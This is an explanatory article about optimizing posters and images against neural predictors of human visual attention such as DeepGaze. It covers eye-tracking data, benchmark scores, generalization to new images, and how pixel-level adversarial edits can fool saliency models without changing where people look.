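# What happens when content is optimized against a learned model of human visual attention

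## What does it mean to optimize content against a model of visual attention?

An attention predictor is a neural network trained on recordings of human gaze to predict where people will look in a new image. Designers and advertisers use these predictions to check a layout before the public sees it. Optimizing content against such a model means changing an image, or choosing among several, to get more of the predicted gaze where they want it.

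For example, a designer might advertise a kettle with a poster that has the kettle in the lower right corner, a smiling woman filling the left half, and a headline across the top. The client wants people to notice the kettle first. A model of visual attention predicts that the kettle will get 10% of viewers' gaze and the woman's face 40%, so the designer edits the poster until the kettle's predicted share reaches 25%. People may then look at the kettle more than they did before, or the edits may only have produced a poster that the model gets wrong.

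### From eye movements to a saliency map

Human vision is sharp only at the fovea, the centre of the retina, which covers about 2 degrees of the visual field, roughly a thumb's width at arm's length. To see detail elsewhere, people move their eyes about three times a second in fast jumps called saccades. They take in almost nothing during these jumps and see mainly in the pauses between them, called fixations. Fixations last 200 to 300 milliseconds on average, according to *Eye movements when viewing advertisements* (Higgins, Leinenger and Rayner, 2014). *Modelling fixation locations using spatial point processes* (Barthelmé, Trukenbrod and colleagues, 2012) notes that single fixations range from under 100 milliseconds to more than a second.

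An eye tracker films the eye, estimates the direction of gaze from the footage, and sorts the recording into saccades and fixations. *Stimulus Center Bias Persists Irrespective of Its Position on the Display* (Mairon and Ben-Shahar, 2025) used a typical setup. Twenty students sat 67 centimetres from a screen, with their chins on a rest, and viewed photographs for three seconds each. They had no task, but were told to expect a memory test, which was a sham to keep them attentive. Researchers call this free viewing, and most predictors learn from such data.

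The missing task matters because where people look depends on what they are trying to do. In a classic demonstration that Higgins and colleagues recount, people viewed a painting of a man entering a family's room. They looked mostly at faces when asked how long the man had been away, but looked more at the furniture and clothes when asked how well off the family was. Someone looking for the bus timetable next to the kettle poster also has a task, so their gaze may differ from that of a free viewer.

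Gaze is also not quite the same as attention. People can attend to a spot without looking at it, and attention normally moves to the next spot shortly before the eyes do. The two stay close enough that most researchers treat fixations as good evidence of attention, but Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2*, remind newcomers that fixations are a proxy for attention, which nobody measures directly.

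A saliency map shows the share of gaze that each location in an image receives. To estimate one from recorded fixations, researchers treat the fixations as random draws from an unknown probability distribution over the image. The standard method places a small Gaussian bump, often one degree of visual angle wide, on every fixation and averages the bumps. *Raising the Ceiling* (Agrawal, Hollmann and Kümmerer, 2026) gives about 15 viewers per image as typical. If 15 people make ten fixations each on the kettle poster and 15 of those 150 fixations land on the kettle, its measured share is about 10%. Even the human map is therefore an estimate based on fairly few fixations.

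Part of any such map reflects centre bias, the tendency to look near the middle of an image whatever it shows. Some of this bias arises because photographers put their subjects in the middle, but it persists even when the interesting content lies at the edges. When Mairon and Ben-Shahar showed photographs well to the left or right of where viewers had been looking, the first few fixations still tended towards the centre of the photograph, wherever it was on the screen.

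### How a predictor works

In 1985, Koch and Ullman proposed that the visual system combines simple features into one map of conspicuous places, called a saliency map. *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis* (Itti, Koch and Niebur, 1998) implemented this idea as a program with 42 hand-designed feature maps for contrasts of intensity, colour and orientation. Models that learn from human gaze came later, and since about 2014 deep neural networks trained on fixations have dominated the field.

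Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2016) introduced DeepGaze II, which is simple enough to follow from end to end. The model first passes an image through VGG-19, a network that other researchers had trained to recognise objects in photographs. Each layer produces feature maps, which are grids of numbers that record how strongly some visual pattern is present at each place in the image. DeepGaze II takes 2,560 of these maps from late in the network and leaves VGG-19 unchanged.

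A much smaller readout network then turns the 2,560 numbers at each location into a single score. It has four layers, with 16, 32, 2 and 1 outputs, and it treats every location separately. It cannot learn to detect a new pattern. All it can learn is which of the patterns that VGG-19 already detects tend to go with human fixations. The model blurs the resulting grid of scores, adds the logarithm of the centre bias, and passes the sum through a softmax, a function that exponentiates every value and divides by the total:

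p(x, y) = exp(S(x, y) + log b(x, y)) / Σ exp(S + log b)

S is the blurred score, b is the centre bias, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole image. Exponentiating a logarithm undoes it, so the formula amounts to multiplying exp(S) by b. If two places have equal scores but people generally look at one twice as often, that place gets twice the predicted gaze. A designer could therefore raise the kettle's predicted gaze just by moving it towards the middle.

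Training adjusts the readout and the width of the blur to maximise the average log probability of all the fixations in the data, so that the map gives high probability to the places where people looked. Kümmerer and colleagues trained first on 10,000 images, using mouse movements as a substitute for gaze, and then on 1,003 photographs with real eye tracking.

*Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge, 2025) presents a successor that keeps the same general approach but replaces VGG-19, now an old network, with two newer ones, CLIP and DINOv2, and processes the image at several sizes. Its readout has only 26,460 trained parameters. The model took first place on the field's main benchmark and, like its predecessor, ends in a softmax.

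### Where, whether, how soon and how long

Because the softmax divides by a sum over the whole image, the map can show only how attention is distributed within the image, not how much attention the image attracts. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the map unchanged, and its values total one whether the poster is dull or arresting.

The kettle's number is its share of the poster's total, so it can rise without any change to the kettle. Suppose the exponentiated values add up to 1 over the kettle, 4 over the face, 3 over the headline and 2 over everything else. The kettle's share is then one tenth. If the designer dims the face until its total falls from 4 to 1, and the other values stay the same, the kettle's share rises to one seventh, about 14%. But a poster with a dimmed face may well stop fewer people in the street.

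*Spatial statistics and attentional dynamics in scene viewing* (2014) distinguishes the intensity of fixations, which gives the expected number in any region, from their density, which is the intensity divided by its total over the screen. A saliency map that sums to one is a density. A poster that gets three fixations from a passer-by can have the same density as one that gets thirty, because dividing by the total removes the count. Designers usually see these forecasts as heatmaps, which are coloured overlays. Agrawal and colleagues point out that software that rescales the colours for each image can make an almost even spread of gaze look as "hot" as a sharp peak, so two posters' heatmaps cannot be compared by eye.

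"Capturing attention" could mean at least four things for the kettle poster. The saliency map predicts one of them, which is where people's fixations fall when they are already looking at the poster.

Whether anybody looks at all is a separate matter, and it depends heavily on what else is in view. Higgins and colleagues describe one study in which advertisements with larger pictures were more likely to draw a fixation when many competed on a page, as in a supermarket circular. In another study, advertisements that stood alone in magazines were more likely to draw a fixation if they had larger text, but not if they had larger pictures. The two studies differed in too many ways to support a firm rule. Still, a predictor given only the poster has no information about the street around it.

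How long people look is a separate quantity, which researchers usually measure as dwell time. *Pun processing in advertising posters*, an eye-tracking study, divides each poster into picture, headline, main text and brand name and adds up the durations of all fixations in each area. DeepGaze II is trained only on fixation locations, so a fixation of a tenth of a second counts as much as one of a full second. Its map therefore does not predict even the share of viewing time each area receives.

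The client asked for the kettle to be noticed *first*, but the map pools fixations from the whole viewing period and drops their order. A region with 25% of the fixations might have received them early or late. The predictor doesn't forecast what the client wants, so the designer has used "largest share" instead.

These measures often move together. In a study of yellow-pages directories that Higgins and colleagues review, people were more likely to look at colour advertisements than at black-and-white ones, and they looked at them sooner and for longer. The results for size were mixed. People were more likely to look at large advertisements, but small display advertisements got more fixations for their area, so whether size "captures attention" depends on which measure is used.

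Advertisers have mostly wanted to know things that a saliency map doesn't show. Their attention metrics began as measures of "whether and how long" someone looked at an advertisement, according to CIMM and IAB's *Attention Measurement Playbook for Marketers* (2025). The current industry standard, IAB and MRC's *Attention Measurement Guidelines* (2025), separates viewability, the opportunity to see an advertisement, from attention, which is whether a person saw it and to what depth. The predictive models that the standard describes have little in common with saliency predictors except the name, and work mainly from signals such as time on screen and scrolling.

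### Four ways to raise the score

Optimization pressure is how hard a method pushes an image away from where it started. The gentlest method is to pick the best of several drafts. For example, a designer makes eight kettle posters, runs the predictor on each, and keeps the one with the highest share of predicted attention on the kettle. The predictor doesn't affect how the posters are made, and a person thought each one worth drawing. The pressure grows with the number of drafts, so choosing among ten thousand computer-made variants is less gentle.

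Restricted edits start from one image and change it only in approved ways. *Adversarial Attacks on Human Vision* (Mateescu and Bajić, 2022) describes the basic loop: compute the saliency map, compare it with a target map, adjust the image, and repeat until the gap is small or stops shrinking. In one early system it reviews, the user ranks the parts of a picture by importance, and the program alters brightness, colour saturation and sharpness, within set limits, until the predicted saliency matches the ranking. For the kettle, this might mean making the kettle redder and the background greyer. *Enabling delightful user experiences via predictive models of human attention* (He and Kohlhoff, 2023) reports that Google researchers used a modern neural predictor to recolour or slightly warp a distracting region until its predicted saliency fell. They also used the predictor to steer a learned filter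 and an image generator, which restrict the edits much less than recolouring does.

A third method uses the attention predictor to train an image generator. An engineer either runs the predictor over many pictures and trains the generator to produce images that fit a given map, or trains the generator to improve the predictor's score directly. A designer can then ask for a kettle poster that draws viewers' gaze to the kettle, and the generator may change the composition, for example by turning the woman's head or leaving her out. This can apply more or less optimization pressure than restricted editing, depending on the case. A generator held close to ordinary photographs may stray less from them than a long run of loosely limited edits would.

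The last method has no limits except those the user adds. Every step in a predictor like DeepGaze II is differentiable, so a computer can work out, for each pixel, which tiny change would most increase the kettle's predicted share. It makes all those changes at once, then repeats the process. This is gradient descent applied to the picture instead of the network. A poster of 1,024 by 768 pixels with three colour channels has 2,359,296 numbers to adjust, compared with a handful for a recolouring, and the result may not resemble anything a designer would draw. If the changes are too slight for people to notice but the prediction still changes a lot, the image is an adversarial example.

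### Predicted gaze as a proxy

Whichever method the designer uses, the predictor's forecast is the last in a chain of proxies, or measurable stand-ins for what the client wants. The client wants sales, and attention stands in for sales, although IAB and MRC warn against treating attention as a measure of results. Gaze stands in for attention, and the forecast stands in for gaze. Optimization can make the forecast a less reliable proxy for gaze.

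A predictor's figure for the kettle equals the share of attention people would give it plus some error. A search for high figures favours posters on which the kettle draws the eye, but it equally favours posters on which the error is large and positive. Eight drafts offer few errors to choose from, but a search over two million numbers can find errors that no photograph in the training data would have exposed. The same concern applies to reward models, which learn from human judgements and score another model's outputs during its training.

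Predictors have learned real regularities in where people look, so if the easiest way to raise the kettle's score is to make it brighter than its surroundings, people may well look at it more. But the score alone can't show whether a change draws people's gaze or only raises the prediction. Mateescu and Bajić stress that many different images fit the same target map, and the map doesn't show which of them would work on a human viewer. They also observe that researchers call this kind of method an adversarial attack when it targets a machine vision system. An optimized poster could be an attack on the viewer's gaze, on the predictor, or partly on both.

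Only eye tracking can show whether a predicted gain in attention is real. Suppose the model predicts that the edits will raise the kettle's share of attention from 10% to 25%, a gain of 15 percentage points, but among real viewers it rises from 10% to 16%, a gain of 6. The realised share, which is the measured gain divided by the predicted gain, is then 0.4. A value near 1 would mean that the prediction remained accurate after optimization, and a value near 0 that the optimizer had mostly exploited the model's errors. A negative value would mean that the edits had drawn attention away from the kettle.

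## How well do these models predict where people look?

On ordinary photographs, the best attention predictors predict where a new viewer will look almost as well as a map of where other people looked. They do worse on datasets they weren't trained on, and the predictors researchers have tested on paintings do even worse. Nobody had optimized any of these images against a predictor, so the scores are weaker evidence than they seem of how well a predictor would work on the edited kettle poster.

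### Five scores for one map

Researchers test a predictor by running it on images for which they already have gaze recordings and comparing its map with the fixations. For example, an image might have only five places, which the predictor gives the values 1, 1, 2, 4 and 2. The recording might contain two fixations, one on the third place, which has a value of 2, and one on the fourth, which has a value of 4.

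Normalized scanpath saliency (NSS) measures how far the values at the fixated places lie above the map's average, in standard deviations:

NSS = (1/N) Σ (s(xᵢ) − μ) / σ

Here s(xᵢ) is the map's value at fixation i, N is the number of fixations, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the whole map. The five values have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.10. The fixation on the 4 scores about 1.8 and the fixation on the 2 scores 0, so the average, which is the NSS, is 0.91. A map unrelated to people's gaze would score about 0.

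AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that the map gives a fixated place a higher value than a comparison place, with ties counting half:

AUC = P(s(fixated) > s(comparison)) + ½ P(s(fixated) = s(comparison))

If the comparison place is equally likely to be any of the five, the 4 wins 90% of the time and the 2 wins 60%, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing would give 0.5. Because of centre bias, a map with a blob in the middle gets a good AUC without using the image. Shuffled AUC removes this advantage by taking the comparison places from where people looked in other images.

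Information gain treats the map as a probability distribution p and compares it with a baseline b:

IG = (1/N) Σ [log₂ p(xᵢ) − log₂ b(xᵢ)]

Dividing the five values by their total gives 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. Against a baseline of 0.2 everywhere, the fixation at 0.4 gains 1 bit and the one at 0.2 gains nothing, so the information gain is 0.5 bits per fixation. Researchers usually use the centre bias as the baseline. With that baseline, a score of 0 means the predictor got nothing useful from the image's content.

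Two more scores compare the predicted map P with a measured map G, after scaling both to sum to one:

CC = cov(P, G) / (σ_P σ_G)

KL = Σ G log(G / P)

A perfect prediction has a correlation coefficient (CC) of 1 and a KL divergence of 0. KL divergence grows quickly when the predictor assigns almost no probability to a place where people looked. In the five-place image, half of the measured gaze falls on each of the two fixated places, and the prediction has a CC of 0.75 and a KL divergence of 0.57. With real data, both scores also depend on how the researchers blurred the fixations into a map.

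A map that does best on one score can do badly on another. Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge showed this in *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* by simulating fixations from a distribution they had defined. Even with the true distribution known, no single map came first on every score. For example, CC favours a blurred copy of that distribution, while shuffled AUC favours a copy with the centre bias divided out.

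Two predictors can have nearly the same AUC but very different NSS scores. On MIT300, a standard set of test photographs, Clueify has an AUC of 0.881 and DeepGaze IIE, a successor to DeepGaze II, has 0.883. But Clueify's NSS is only 1.49, against 2.53 for DeepGaze IIE, according to results listed in Kümmerer and colleagues' 2025 study of dataset bias. AUC depends only on the order of the values, so changing the 4 in the five-place map to 400 would leave the AUC at 0.75. A predictor can therefore rank the parts of a poster correctly and still get their shares of gaze badly wrong, and the kettle's number is one of those shares.

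### The ceiling and the current leader

People look at different things, so no single map can predict every fixation. To find the ceiling on how well fixations can be predicted, researchers build a map from all viewers but one and score it on the remaining viewer's fixations. They repeat this for every viewer and average the results. If they included that viewer, the map would be scored on fixations used to build it. Agrawal and colleagues found that this mistake inflates the ceiling by 0.30 to 0.35 bits per fixation on MIT1003, a set of 1,003 photographs.

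By 2025, Kümmerer and colleagues' model DeepGaze MSDB had passed the ceiling on two of the field's three main test sets. On one of them, COCO-Freeview, its AUC was 0.897, compared with 0.883 for the map from other viewers. Yet the model still made obvious mistakes, such as missing fixations on an abstract drawing. The ceiling was too low because fixations from a handful of viewers, all blurred by the same amount, make a rather poor map.

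Agrawal and colleagues built a better one in 2026. They made the blur narrow where fixations cluster, as on a face, and wide where fixations are sparse. They then mixed the result with the centre bias, an even spread over the image, and the prediction of DeepGaze MSDB itself, choosing the weights for each image that best predicted the left-out viewers. This raised the ceiling on all three test sets of the MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark, the field's standard ranking, where DeepGaze MSDB was the leading model as of May 2026:

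| Test set | Leader's AUC | Old ceiling, AUC | New ceiling, AUC | Leader's information gain | New ceiling, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT300 | 0.894 | 0.899 | 0.905 | 1.26 | 1.45 |
| CAT2000 | 0.887 | 0.885 | 0.891 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| COCO-Freeview | 0.897 | 0.883 | 0.900 | 1.07 | 1.14 |

The leading model thus achieves 87%, 88% and 94% of the information gain that the new ceiling allows. DeepGaze IIE, the previous leader, had an information gain of 1.07 on MIT300.

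Agrawal and colleagues include DeepGaze MSDB in the ceiling used to judge it, which looks circular. They reply that the model contributes what people tend to look at in other images, and that its prediction doesn't use the fixation being tested. That answers the concern about leaked test data, but the mixture could put all its weight on DeepGaze MSDB, so the ceiling can hardly fall below that model's own score. The variable blur is better evidence that models can still improve, because it raised the ceiling without any predictor, even on a dataset with 200 viewers per image.

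Errors on some images are also much larger than the averages. On the six images where DeepGaze MSDB did worst, it lost between 0.84 and 1.0 bits per fixation, about five times the average gap on MIT300. Two of the six were paintings. In a river scene, the model missed road markings in the foreground that people looked at only because of how the scene was composed. It also gave more weight to text in large or decorative type than to text that mattered to viewers, such as an artist's name on a small ticket. It might well make the same error on a poster with a big headline.

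### Moving to unfamiliar images

The benchmark leader was trained on images and viewers much like those in the tests. In the same 2025 study, Kümmerer and colleagues measured how much this helps. They used five eye-tracking datasets: MIT1003, CAT2000, COCO-Freeview, DAEMONS and FIGRIM. People looked freely in all but FIGRIM, where they had to spot repeated pictures, so the researchers kept only the gaze data from each picture's first appearance.

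A model trained on all five datasets had an average information gain of 1.03 bits per fixation. A model trained on one dataset and tested on another scored more than 40% lower, at roughly 0.58. Training on all four datasets other than the test dataset raised the score to 0.77, so the larger and more varied training data recovered 42% of the loss.

The researchers then took the model trained on four datasets and adjusted fewer than 20 numbers to fit the fifth. Ten of these set how much weight the model gives to patterns of different sizes, and a few others describe the centre bias and its strength. One sets the width of the final blur, and another, the priority scaling, sets how much more gaze high-scoring places attract than the rest. These adjustments raised the average to 0.97, closing 76% of the remaining gap. The centre bias and the size weights accounted for most of the improvement.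 Five to ten images with gaze data were enough to beat the average settings, and about 50 gave nearly the full benefit.

Much of the models' error, then, came from viewing conditions, such as how large the images appeared and how long people saw them, more than from the content of the pictures. Such errors can still greatly change the forecast for the kettle. Priority scaling multiplies the scores before the softmax, so if the right factor is 1.5 times the one in use, a model will predict that a face gets only four times as much gaze as the kettle when it should get eight times as much (4 to the power of 1.5 is 8, leaving blur and centre bias aside). AUC does not detect this error because the face still ranks above the kettle. Averaged over the five datasets, AUC differed by only 0.015 between a model trained without the dataset being tested and one trained on all five, while information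 gain differed by a quarter.

The size of the loss varied a lot between datasets. On MIT300, a version not trained on the matching training set reached 1.20 bits, compared with 1.25 for the version trained on everything. On CAT2000, the figures were 0.20 and 0.49. SALICON is a dataset of mouse movements collected online. With average settings, a model not trained on SALICON did slightly worse on it than the centre bias alone. After adaptation, the model reached 0.26 bits, close to the 0.31 of a model trained on SALICON.

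A design team could apply this fix fairly easily by tracking people's eyes as they look at 50 posters in the setting where the new one will hang. However, the same adjusted numbers apply to every image, so they can correct a centre bias that is too strong but not a mistake about a single object, such as a kettle, in one image.

*Attend to Anything* (Zhao, Xian and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve the same problem by giving the model, along with each image, a short description of the kind of material and viewing situation, such as "a shop's product page with dense text". The model did best with the right description, less well with a generic one, and worst with a wrong one. Its CC was higher than that of SUM, an earlier predictor that also covers several kinds of image, on all three of the following sets, but the improvement was smallest on e-commerce images, the material closest to advertising.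 The new model scored 0.831 against SUM's 0.768 on MIT1003, 0.743 against 0.731 on web pages, and 0.797 against 0.789 on e-commerce images.

Their results don't include MIT300 or DeepGaze MSDB, so they don't show which model is better. Their model's AUC of 0.923 on MIT1003 is higher than the 0.905 that Kümmerer and colleagues report for their own. However, UNISAL, an older predictor that appears in both comparisons, gets 0.902 in one and 0.887 in the other. Differences between the two teams' test procedures could therefore account for most of the gap.

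Paintings are a harder test, because painters arrange a picture to guide the eye, as poster designers do. *AVAtt* (Kerkouri, Tliba and colleagues, 2026) recorded 152 people looking freely at 283 paintings. Using the gaze map from half of each painting's viewers to predict where the other half looked gave an NSS of 1.58. The best model tested, UNISAL, scored 1.27, and the centre bias alone scored 0.77. UNISAL therefore closed about 60% of the gap between the centre bias, which uses no information about the painting, and the prediction from other viewers' gaze. DeepGaze IIE did slightly worse than UNISAL. *AVAtt* did not test DeepGaze MSDB, which may do better, though paintings were also among its worst failures.

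A model can be tested on unfamiliar viewers as well as unfamiliar images. *Human versus Computer Vision* (Sirotkina, 2026) used webcam recordings of 2,993 American adults looking at 83 news images at home. A plain blob in the centre of the image predicted where they looked better than DeepGaze IIE did, with an AUC of 0.715 against 0.692. On MIT1003, DeepGaze IIE scores 0.905 and the blob 0.828, but DeepGaze IIE was trained on that dataset.

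With the centre bias removed, the four neural networks in Sirotkina's test scored between 0.534 and 0.543, while a map from 256 other viewers of the same image scored 0.547. The networks therefore achieved most of the human map's advantage over chance. But webcams locate gaze only roughly, and even the human map scored only slightly above chance, so this test barely separates good predictors from excellent ones.

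Sirotkina also found that different groups look at much the same places but for different lengths of time. In a museum study, visitors over 75 held each fixation 23% longer than young adults and made 17% fewer of them. The exception was text, where children aged three to six, most of whom can't read, spent 6.4% of their fixation time and young adults spent 21.6%. The networks gave text 13.6% of the map for everybody, which fits neither group. More data of the usual kind may not help much, because in the collection Zhao and colleagues assembled to train their model, fewer than 1% of the viewers were over 36 and more than half of the data came from mouse movements.

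### Appearance and meaning

A model could predict fixations well from visual patterns alone, without representing what a scene means. Pedziwiatr, Kümmerer and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Meaning maps and saliency models based on deep convolutional neural networks* by comparing DeepGaze II with meaning maps, which researchers make by cutting a picture into small overlapping patches and asking people who haven't seen the whole picture how meaningful each patch is. DeepGaze II predicted fixations better than the meaning maps. The team then changed the relation between an object and its surroundings, as one might by moving a kettle from a stove to a bed. People's gaze responded to the change in meaning, but neither DeepGaze II's predictions nor the meaning maps did.

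The researchers who devised meaning maps replied in *Meaning maps capture the density of local semantic features in scenes* that they had left context out on purpose, and that there was no reason to think raters had ignored their instructions and judged physical features instead. This defends meaning maps as a measure of local meaning, but it doesn't change the result about DeepGaze II.

*Deep saliency models learn low-, mid-, and high-level features* analyzed DeepGaze II and two similar models and found that they mainly learn features associated with high-level meaning and low-level saliency. But the models need not register meaning to learn such features, because meaningful things such as faces and signs also have a typical look.

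One way to separate meaning from basic visual properties is to warp part of a scene so that it keeps those properties but becomes unrecognizable. People then rate that part as less meaningful. *Transformers bridge vision and language to estimate and understand scene meaning* reports that three leading deep saliency models failed this test, while the paper's own model, trained to estimate meaning, passed.

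The most recent evidence, from October 2026, supports the same conclusion. In *Semantic Saliency from Multi-Modal Large Language Model Scene Understanding Maps*, Wen, Skaza and colleagues (2026) compared gaze maps within 18 pairs of pictures that look alike but mean different things. The human maps came from recordings of 45 people describing the scenes. The typical correlation between the two human maps in a pair was 0.25, so people looked at rather different places in the two pictures. The correlation between the two maps predicted by DeepGaze IIE was typically 0.95.

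Some of this difference has more ordinary causes. Random variation among the 45 viewers lowers the human correlation, and any centre bias in the predictions raises the model's. The viewers also had a task, while DeepGaze IIE was trained on free-viewing data. These factors probably don't account for the whole gap between 0.25 and 0.95. Nobody has yet published the same test for DeepGaze MSDB or the model of Zhao and colleagues.

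Another result from Wen and colleagues seems to point in the opposite direction. They built a rival method that removes each object from a picture in turn, has a language model describe what is left, and scores the object by how much the description changes. This method's top-ranked object drew about as much viewing time as DeepGaze IIE's top-ranked object. The same was true for 40 other pictures that 6,720 people had looked at freely.

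Both findings can hold because appearance is usually a good guide to meaning. In most photographs, people, faces and readable signs matter most to the story, and they have the visual patterns that predictors learn to favour. In the paintings that Kerkouri and colleagues studied, faces covered 5% of the area of the works that contained them and drew 20% of the fixations. A predictor that detects faces by their appearance will do well on such images whether or not it represents why people look at them. But an optimizer can change how the kettle looks without making it more important to viewers, and ordinary test images rarely separate appearance from meaning.

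### Why a good test score doesn't carry over

A benchmark score is an average over images that people chose without using the predictor, whereas an optimizer tends to select images that the predictor scores too highly.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that a designer has many kettle posters, and that the kettle's true share of gaze varies among them with a standard deviation σ_T. The predictor's error varies with a standard deviation σ_E. If both follow bell curves and are unrelated, and the designer picks the poster with the highest prediction, the expected gain over an average poster satisfies:

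measured gain / predicted gain = σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_E²)

This ratio is the realised share, the fraction of the predicted gain that is real. If the true share of gaze has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points across posters and the prediction error has a standard deviation of 2, the realised share is 16/20, or 0.8. The best of eight posters would then have a predicted gain of about 6.4 points and a real gain of about 5.1. The best of ten thousand would have a predicted gain of about 17 points and a real gain of about 14. In both cases the real gain is smaller than predicted, but searching more posters still increases it.

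If the candidates are instead slight retouchings of one poster, so that the true share varies by only 1 point while the error still varies by 2, the realised share drops to 1/5, or 0.2. The predictor's typical error is the same size as before, but the candidates differ less, and no benchmark score measures how much they differ.

Assuming that errors follow a bell curve is also generous to the predictor. Suppose it makes a huge error on one image in every ten thousand. A test set of 300 photographs has only a 3% chance of containing such an image, and one such error would barely change the average. A search through ten thousand candidates has a 63% chance of including one, and will probably choose it if the predictor's error is an overestimate. A program that follows the predictor's gradients can seek out such errors directly, and it can produce images unlike ordinary photographs, as adversarial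 examples do. A vendor's accuracy figure has the same limits if it comes from images that nobody had optimized.

Benchmarks also score each picture separately, by how well the predicted map fits people's gaze on it. Someone editing a poster needs to know whether a *change* in the prediction goes with a change in gaze between two versions of the same picture. A model can do well at the first task and badly at the second. The paired pictures of Wen and colleagues come closer to the designer's problem than any leaderboard does, and there people's gaze moved while the prediction hardly did. An optimizer would search for the opposite case, in which the prediction moves but people's gaze doesn't.

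## What happens when pixels are changed freely to please the model?

An optimizer free to change every pixel can make an attention predictor output a very different gaze map for a picture that looks the same to people. Researchers showed this for several predictors between 2017 and 2024. Image-editing networks with less freedom have exploited predictors in a way people can see, by drawing marks like scribbled text wherever the predictor was supposed to predict more gaze.

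### The same picture with a different map

Gatys, Kümmerer and colleagues (2017), in *Guiding human gaze with convolutional neural networks*, wanted to edit photographs so that people would look more, or less, at a chosen object. They used DeepGaze II as the guide and left out its centre bias, so that only the content of the picture could change the map. Their optimizer had to make this total as small as possible:

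L = λ₁ L_saliency + λ₂ L_feature + λ₃ L_texture + λ₄ L_adversarial

L_saliency is the KL divergence between the target saliency map and the map DeepGaze II predicted. The other three terms were meant to keep the picture natural. L_feature penalizes changes to the content and L_texture changes to the overall look. L_adversarial comes from a second network that learns to tell edited patches from original ones. The λs set how much each term counts.

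The most flexible way to reduce the total is to adjust the pixels of one photograph directly. Gatys and colleagues did this and got pictures that people could not tell from the originals, although DeepGaze II predicted the requested map. They report this as an observation, without figures or gaze recordings. Still, if people can't tell two pictures apart, they have no reason to look at them differently, so almost none of the predicted gain would be realised, however large it was.

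The terms meant to keep the picture natural did not prevent this, and may have encouraged it. Only L_saliency rewards changes to the photograph, while the other terms penalize them. The total loss is therefore lowest for a picture that changes the prediction and almost nothing else. On the kettle poster, making the kettle redder would incur a penalty, but a faint pattern that only the model responds to would incur almost none. A designer who penalizes changes to the original poster could therefore be steering the optimizer towards an adversarial example.

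Aberman, He and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Saliency Prior for Reducing Visual Distraction*, had the opposite aim of making distracting parts of a photograph less noticeable. In one demonstration, they added noise to a picture and optimized the noise to lower the saliency a model predicted for the conspicuous regions. The model then rated those regions as inconspicuous, though they still stood out to the human eye. The optimization penalized changes only outside the chosen region, so the noise inside it didn't have to be faint.

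This demonstration is a single picture that the researchers judged by eye, but it complements the result of Gatys and colleagues by showing that a model can also be badly wrong about changes that people can see. Aberman and colleagues attribute the failure to "vacant regions" of the model, meaning kinds of image absent from its training photographs. Their actual editing method allowed only restricted operations such as recolouring and warping.

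*Adversarial Attacks against Deep Saliency Models* (2019) tested attacks on five deep attention predictors and variants of them, and kept the changes below 0.07 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). Before the attacks, the predicted maps had correlations of about 0.70 to 0.81 with human gaze. Attacks that aimed for a particular wrong map lowered the correlations to between 0.27 and 0.42. Some correlation was likely to remain, because two gaze maps often overlap, especially near the middle of the picture. Attacks that aimed only to make the map wrong lowered the correlations below zero, so the models tended to predict less gaze where people look more.

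A limit of 0.07 is not especially strict, since it allows a pixel to change by about 18 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. A change of that size could show up as grain on a plain wall, although the attack concentrated its changes on relatively few pixels, which makes them harder to notice. The study is stronger evidence that the models fail than that people can't see the changes that cause the failure.

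Such changes can matter even if no person looks at the picture differently. Social media sites have used attention predictors to decide which part of a photograph to keep in a thumbnail, and in 2020 Twitter faced a lawsuit because its automatic cropping had hidden a copyright notice. Doshisha University's *Enhancing Automatic Image Cropping Models with Advanced Adversarial Techniques* (2024) describes imperceptible changes to pictures that moved the predicted gaze to a chosen region, such as a watermark, so that the cropping program kept it. The changes were up to 62.5% smaller than those of earlier methods. Fooling the predictor was enough for this purpose, but it isn't enough for the kettle's maker, who needs people to look.

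### How tiny changes add up

A saliency map contains far less information than the picture it describes. Gatys and colleagues used pictures of 512 by 512 pixels, each with 786,432 numbers to adjust, three per pixel. The late layers of VGG-19, the recognition network inside DeepGaze II, reduce such a picture to a 32 by 32 grid, so the whole map depends on only 1,024 scores, one for every 768 numbers in the picture.

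This is why so many different pictures fit the same map. Restricting an editor to one feature, such as brightness, still leaves more than one possible edit. Mateescu and Bajić point out that brightening an object and darkening its surroundings can have the same effect. Most of the pictures that fit a map look nothing like a photograph, and nobody has compared the model's predictions for them with human gaze.

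Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compare image classifiers, the networks that name what is in a picture, to a "Potemkin village" that works well on naturally occurring data but is exposed as a fake on other inputs. The same description seems to fit attention predictors. But it doesn't explain why these models can fail on a photograph changed so slightly that people see no difference.

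Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation is that many tiny changes can add up. Suppose, for illustration, that the kettle's score is a simple weighted sum of all the numbers in the picture. Changing each number xᵢ by a small amount dᵢ then changes the score by:

change in score = Σ wᵢ dᵢ

Let every weight wᵢ have a size of 0.0001, some positive and some negative, and let every change be 2 brightness steps out of 255, up or down. An optimizer that knows the weights can choose the direction of each change so that all of them raise the score. Random changes mostly cancel out, and their typical total grows only with the square root of how many there are:

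aligned changes: 786,432 × 0.0001 × 2/255 ≈ 0.62

random changes: √786,432 × 0.0001 × 2/255 ≈ 0.0007

Both pictures differ from the original by the same amount at every pixel, yet the aligned changes have almost 900 times the effect of the random ones. If the kettle starts with 10% of the predicted gaze and the other scores stay the same, increasing its score by 0.62 raises its share to about 17% after the softmax. The random changes would raise it only to 10.006%. If the optimizer may use 4 steps instead of 2, the kettle reaches about 28%, more than the designer wanted.

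This also suggests why ordinary testing doesn't reveal the problem. Camera noise and similar small disturbances are more like the random changes, so a predictor can seem stable on thousands of photographs. The 2019 attack study gives direct evidence that the arrangement of the changes matters more than their size. Shuffling the rows or columns of a successful pattern stopped it from working, even though it still contained the same changes.

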